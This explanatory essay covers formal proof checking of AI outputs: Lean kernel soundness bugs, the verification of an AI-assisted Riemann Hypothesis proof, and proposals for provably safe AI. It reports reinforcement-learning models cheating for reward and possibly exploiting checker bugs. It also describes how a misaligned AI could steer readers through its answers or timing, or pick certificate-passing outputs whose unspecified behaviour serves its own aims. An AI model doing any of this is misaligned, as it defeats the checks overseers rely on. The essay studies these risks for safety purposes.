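The pessimist, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years but isn't an expert on Lean, argues that AI companies want reinforcement learning tasks whose results can be checked automatically, and that formal proof is the best such task. Reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and the pessimist notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models were looking for the bugs or came across them while trying to earn rewards. He thinks the only real uncertainty is whether the cheating will get past human reviewers, and he expects that it will.

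The optimist writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library. He agrees that there will be more soundness bugs and that AI systems will exploit them, but he thinks the community will notice in time. Every such exploit has to pass through the exported file, which contains no running code and which people can examine in as many ways as they like. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the false Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean text, the front end reports an error. People can automate tests like this and run them on every definition in a proof. Most commands that a hostile metaprogram needs are also conspicuous and easy to search for.

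The optimist is confident that experts can find a small exploit in a small proof, but he admits that exploits are harder to find in a long one, and models can now write 100 million lines. He also concedes that he has said little about errors in the statement being proved. His argument holds up better on the problem of length, because automatic tests still work on very long proofs.

The Collatz case would not clearly have decided the bet. Gopinathan's report came three days after the disproof was published, which is more than 48 hours. But the pessimist himself doesn't count the case as an example of what he expects. According to him, Kumar used the bug as a joke to launch his company, which relies on Candle, and anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. Mathematicians are also likely to be suspicious of a disproof of Collatz, because most of them believe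 the conjecture. A false proof of something they believe would be much harder to notice, since no counterexample would turn up.

The bet counts only flaws that somebody finds, so the optimist wins even in the worst outcome, where a false proof goes undetected all year.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

Two months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a much larger proof, the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, and almost all mathematicians had expected it to be true. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any claim that Lean had checked a proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* lists them: whether the statement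 is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and answered each question. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that the theorem matched the statement. The official kernel and several independent checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

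Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. None of the checkers used in the Collatz case had such a proof. An attacker who exploited bugs in both the official kernel and Nanoda would still have to get past these two, which would require an error in their correctness proofs or in the software or hardware that runs them.

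Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. Lean compiled all 175,187 files, and the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind them and found no errors. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, an agent from the same company as the model that had helped find the proof. He published the scripts, so a reader who distrusts this connection can repeat every step without Claude Code.

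Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another, although the Collatz bug was in both the official kernel and Lean4Lean. The two verified checkers and the number of people who tried to find something wrong are better reasons for confidence in the case of the Riemann Hypothesis.

Human understanding so far adds little evidence that the proof is correct. Rubinstein has also written a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The version of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright. The guide relies partly on the Lean code, so a reader who doubts the checkers cannot yet use it to confirm the theorem without them.

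## Which outputs of an advanced AI could be certified in this way?

Specialists accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis although nobody fully understood it and nobody can verify the goals of the AI model that helped find it. Some researchers want people to rely on advanced AI mainly, or only, for outputs that a checker can confirm in this way. Their proposals range from proving a single theorem to proving that a power grid will run safely.

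### A machine that may only prove theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, considers the most restrictive version in an imagined conversation. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that an AI with bad goals could choose answers that steer its readers, and could even send a message through the timing of an answer. Alice narrows her proposal several times, until the machine may only output proofs of theorems chosen in advance, written in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A verifier reads each proof, outputs 1 or 0, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work.

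The argument assumes only that people choose the theorem, the verifier is sound, and the machine can affect the world through nothing but that one digit. Under these assumptions, a 1 means that the theorem follows from the axioms of ZF, whatever the machine's goals are. A 0 is much less informative, because the machine may have found a proof and withheld it.

Bob still objects that the machine is now useless for Alice's purpose, which was to protect people from other, more dangerous AIs. Researchers on that problem seldom know exactly which theorem they want and spend most of their effort finding the right statement, so a machine that only proves statements would save them little time. Alice suggests letting the machine propose theorems too, such as the outline of a safe AI design with a proof about it. But a design is a long message to its readers, and Bob fears that it could contain a trick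 that the theorem doesn't rule out.

One of Alice's examples is asking whether ZF proves the Riemann Hypothesis, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. An answer came in November 2026 as a full proof that anyone could download, rather than from a sealed box. Mathematicians are now studying the proof for ideas, so its readers receive far more from the model than one digit. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

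### Proofs about code, hardware and power grids

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose using proofs for much more than theorems. They assume that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is mathematically or physically impossible. They add that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that AI will become good at finding them. People could then demand a proof with every powerful system, without having to understand the proof or the AI that wrote it.

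Tegmark and Omohundro extend proof-carrying code to tamper-resistant hardware that runs only programs with a valid proof. For example, the maker of a DNA-synthesis machine could build it to accept only jobs that come with a proof that they obey the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest extracting what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which is much easier to prove things about.

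*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and sixteen others, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turns this into a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a certificate that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a probability, for instance that

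P(violation) ≤ ε under every version of the world that the model allows.

For a power grid, the model would describe demand, weather and the capacity of each line, and the specification might forbid overloading any line. An AI could propose which power stations to run. If the certificate is valid and the model is right, the operator can follow the plan safely without knowing why the AI chose it. The framework also allows rough models and probabilistic bounds, but they give weaker guarantees.

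ARIA, a British government research agency, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on the same ideas and directed by Dalrymple. The programme planned to use AI to help people write models and specifications, and to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only on certified plans. Since then, AI systems have advanced most clearly in writing the proofs. But the framework needs more than proofs, and for many tasks no proof is possible.

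### Sorting tasks by the evidence they allow

Some answers come with a short certificate. To show that 8,633 is not prime, an AI can return 89 × 97, which the user can check by multiplying. This check takes a fraction of a second even for a 600-digit number, although no known method can factorise most numbers of that size on today's computers.

A claim that a schedule is optimal also needs a bound. Suppose a workshop has two machines and five jobs that take 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 hours. An AI puts the 5-hour and 4-hour jobs on one machine and the rest on the other, so both finish after nine hours. The jobs add up to 18 hours of work, which two machines can't do in less than nine, so no schedule is shorter. With three 5-hour jobs, the same calculation gives a bound of 7½ hours, but two of the jobs have to share a machine, so the minimum is ten. In large problems, proving that no better schedule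 exists can take far more work than finding the schedule, as it did for the round trip through Sweden.

A formal proof can certify a theorem or a program that has to meet an exact specification. The proof may be enormous, and the checker is more complicated than multiplication, but if the checker accepts the proof, the whole answer is certified, including the program's behavior on every input the specification allows.

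Other outputs can only be tested on samples. Suppose an AI supplies a program that finds fractures in X-rays. Nobody can define a fracture in terms of pixels, so there is no statement to prove. A hospital can instead try the program on 1,000 random X-rays that specialists have already labelled. If the program's error rate is ε, it gets all of them right with probability (1 − ε)^1000, which is below 5% once ε is above 0.3%. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the program is wrong on fewer than 0.3% of similar X-rays. The hospital would need about three million labelled X-rays to show in the same way that the program is wrong on fewer than one in a million.

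Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld could turn an average like this into a reliable answer for each input because linear functions satisfy an identity that relates their value at one input to their values at others. There is no such identity for X-rays. A hostile solver could also supply a program that fails only when a particular mark appears in the corner of the image, which random tests would almost never include.

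For many other outputs, no useful evidence arrives before people have to decide. A randomised trial can show within months whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but not what the drug does over thirty years. A forecast of a single event can't be confirmed until the event happens. Users can score a forecaster's record, but a deceptive forecaster could be accurate for years and then mislead them once, when it mattered most. Economists can check the arithmetic behind a proposed tax reform but not whether people will respond as the AI predicts, and voters disagree about what a good result would be.

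Nobody seems to have measured how much of what people want from AI falls into each group, but usage figures give a rough idea. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of consumer accounts, Chatterji and colleagues classed only about 4% of messages as programming and nearly 80% as requests for practical guidance, information or writing. Hardly any of those requests have an exact specification. Businesses use AI much more for programming than consumers do, and chip design, cryptography and logistics also have many tasks with exact answers. These tasks are valuable, but they exclude most advice, management, medicine and politics, as well as most of what Bob wanted help with, because there is no certificate for choosing the theorem.

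Much of AI research can be tested on samples, because a developer can change a model and measure its score. Tasks that are easy to check are safer to delegate, but AI also improves at them faster, whether or not the improvement is welcome. Yudkowsky's warning is therefore compatible with the hopes for certified AI.

### A theorem that people can check but not yet explain

Certified AI has come furthest in mathematics. The Riemann Hypothesis suits the method because its statement is short. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function is either a negative even number or a complex number with real part 1/2. The version in Mathlib takes two lines and also excludes the point 1, where zeta is infinite but Lean still requires a value.

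Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the results of the checks on the day of the release. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche, one of the two checkers with their own correctness proofs, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one of the data types in the proof, which was a failure of completeness rather than soundness. Con-leche was new, and its author had written it in response to the year's kernel bugs, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*.

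The proof has since become much shorter. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new versions on 25 November, one of about 300,000 lines meant to be readable and a compact one of about 76,000. Rubinstein and Sutherland both checked the compact version and found no errors. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new code takes an hour or two on an ordinary one.

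Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. This would have removed only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for shortcuts and then condensed it again. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, and no mathematician had read it through. An ordinary proof rewritten this drastically by an untrusted author would need to be refereed again, but here the team could rerun the checkers.

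People have been slower to understand the argument. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two attempts to rewrite all of it in ordinary mathematical language, at 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the writing. By the end of November, nobody had completed an independent human review or reported a serious error.

In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI.

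Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the post in which Kevin Buzzard set out his four questions, shows how even a theorem that is easy to state can be misstated in Lean. A programmer writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. It still compiles, but nobody can prove it.

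An expert would notice this mistake at once, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem. This is reasonable for accidental errors, since a random mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false. The evidence is weaker if the solver also wrote the definitions, because it could adjust them until a proof went through.

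Axiom has also announced an extension of the Riemann proof to other zeta functions. The extension assumes three results as axioms. Root.cz reports that an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and uses only those three, but someone still has to compare them with the published theorems they are supposed to represent.

Readers can also assume that a certificate covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, nearly half of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a checker catches.

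### Programs that arrive with proofs

There is less evidence for software. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* shows that this was still difficult in 2025. An engineer had Claude Code formalise in Lean an old paper on reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once. The agent got about halfway, writing 2,535 lines, and the engineer thought he would have been much faster alone. The worst errors were misunderstandings that Lean didn't reject, which the agent wrote into its comments and later relied on. More than 60% of the code was definitions, which someone would still have to audit.

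*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues, September 2025) reports the broadest success rates. Language models given formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates don't rank them exactly, but part of the gap arises because Dafny and Verus pass most of the proving to the solver Z3, while Lean requires a full proof that its kernel can check. The higher rates in Dafny and Verus therefore come with a larger trusted computing base, which includes Z3.

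These figures are more than a year old and almost certainly too low for current models. By April 2026, AI agents had already written and verified most of lean-zip. There don't seem to be comparable rates for the models of late 2026. Success on the Riemann Hypothesis isn't a substitute, because a programmer, unlike someone proving the hypothesis, usually can't copy the specification from an established library.

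Several companies, including Axiom, Logical Intelligence and &Truth, hope to verify the world's software with Lean, according to Cade Metz of *The New York Times*. Clark Barrett, who runs &Truth with a partner, was also one of Dalrymple's co-authors. The companies hope to do in hours or days what takes experts years. But Metz notes that someone first has to specify how each application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that happens once people use it. Lean-zip's unproved archive code was a small example of this.

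### Proofs concern models, not the physical world

Andrew Dickson made the best-known case against the larger proposals in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. He argues that a proof is about symbols, and applies to a physical system only as far as the symbols describe that system correctly. For a program, the description can be nearly exact, because engineers build processors to follow simple rules. A description of the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, would have to include human bodies and behaviour. Nobody has detailed enough models of these, or the measurements to put into them, and Dickson doesn't expect AI to supply them soon enough to help.

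Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to such criticisms in 2025, arguing mainly that a useful guarantee doesn't need a complete model of the world. Engineers already rely on simplified models with safety margins, and the framework allows a model to include its own uncertainty. People can also start by applying the framework to narrow systems designed to be predictable.

This reply works for a delivery robot, for example. A robot moving at speed v that slows down at a rate a stops within v²/(2a). If its controller never exceeds 2 metres per second, and its brakes always slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second, it stops within half a metre. The proof needs only a lower limit on braking, not a theory of friction between tyres and pavement. On ice the rate might fall to 1, and the robot would then need two metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, but the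 limit it assumed would be false. Because the assumption is explicit, the maker can test the brakes in bad weather or have the robot measure its own grip and slow down when grip is poor.

Nobody knows of a similar limit for deciding whether a new DNA sequence is dangerous. A rule that bans sequences close to known pathogens is easy to state and prove things about, but a capable designer could look for a harmful sequence that isn't close to any of them. Ammann's reply is therefore convincing for machines that engineers can keep within tested limits, but Dickson's objection remains strong for biology and for anything that depends on how people react.

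Very small error bounds can make this difference easy to miss. Suppose a certificate shows that the risk of an accident in the model is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The user can conclude only that the risk is below about 1%. A better proof would barely change that figure, so once the proof is sound, further effort should go into the model.

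### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certified statement may not be the one people had in mind. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match its written paper on Navier–Stokes, where one lemma is stronger than what Lean proved. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but its certificate doesn't show whether the argument in the paper is correct.

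Even when the specification is right, many outputs may satisfy it, and the AI chooses which one the user receives. An AI with its own aims can choose, from the programs that pass the check, the one whose unspecified behaviour, such as its response time on particular inputs, best serves those aims.
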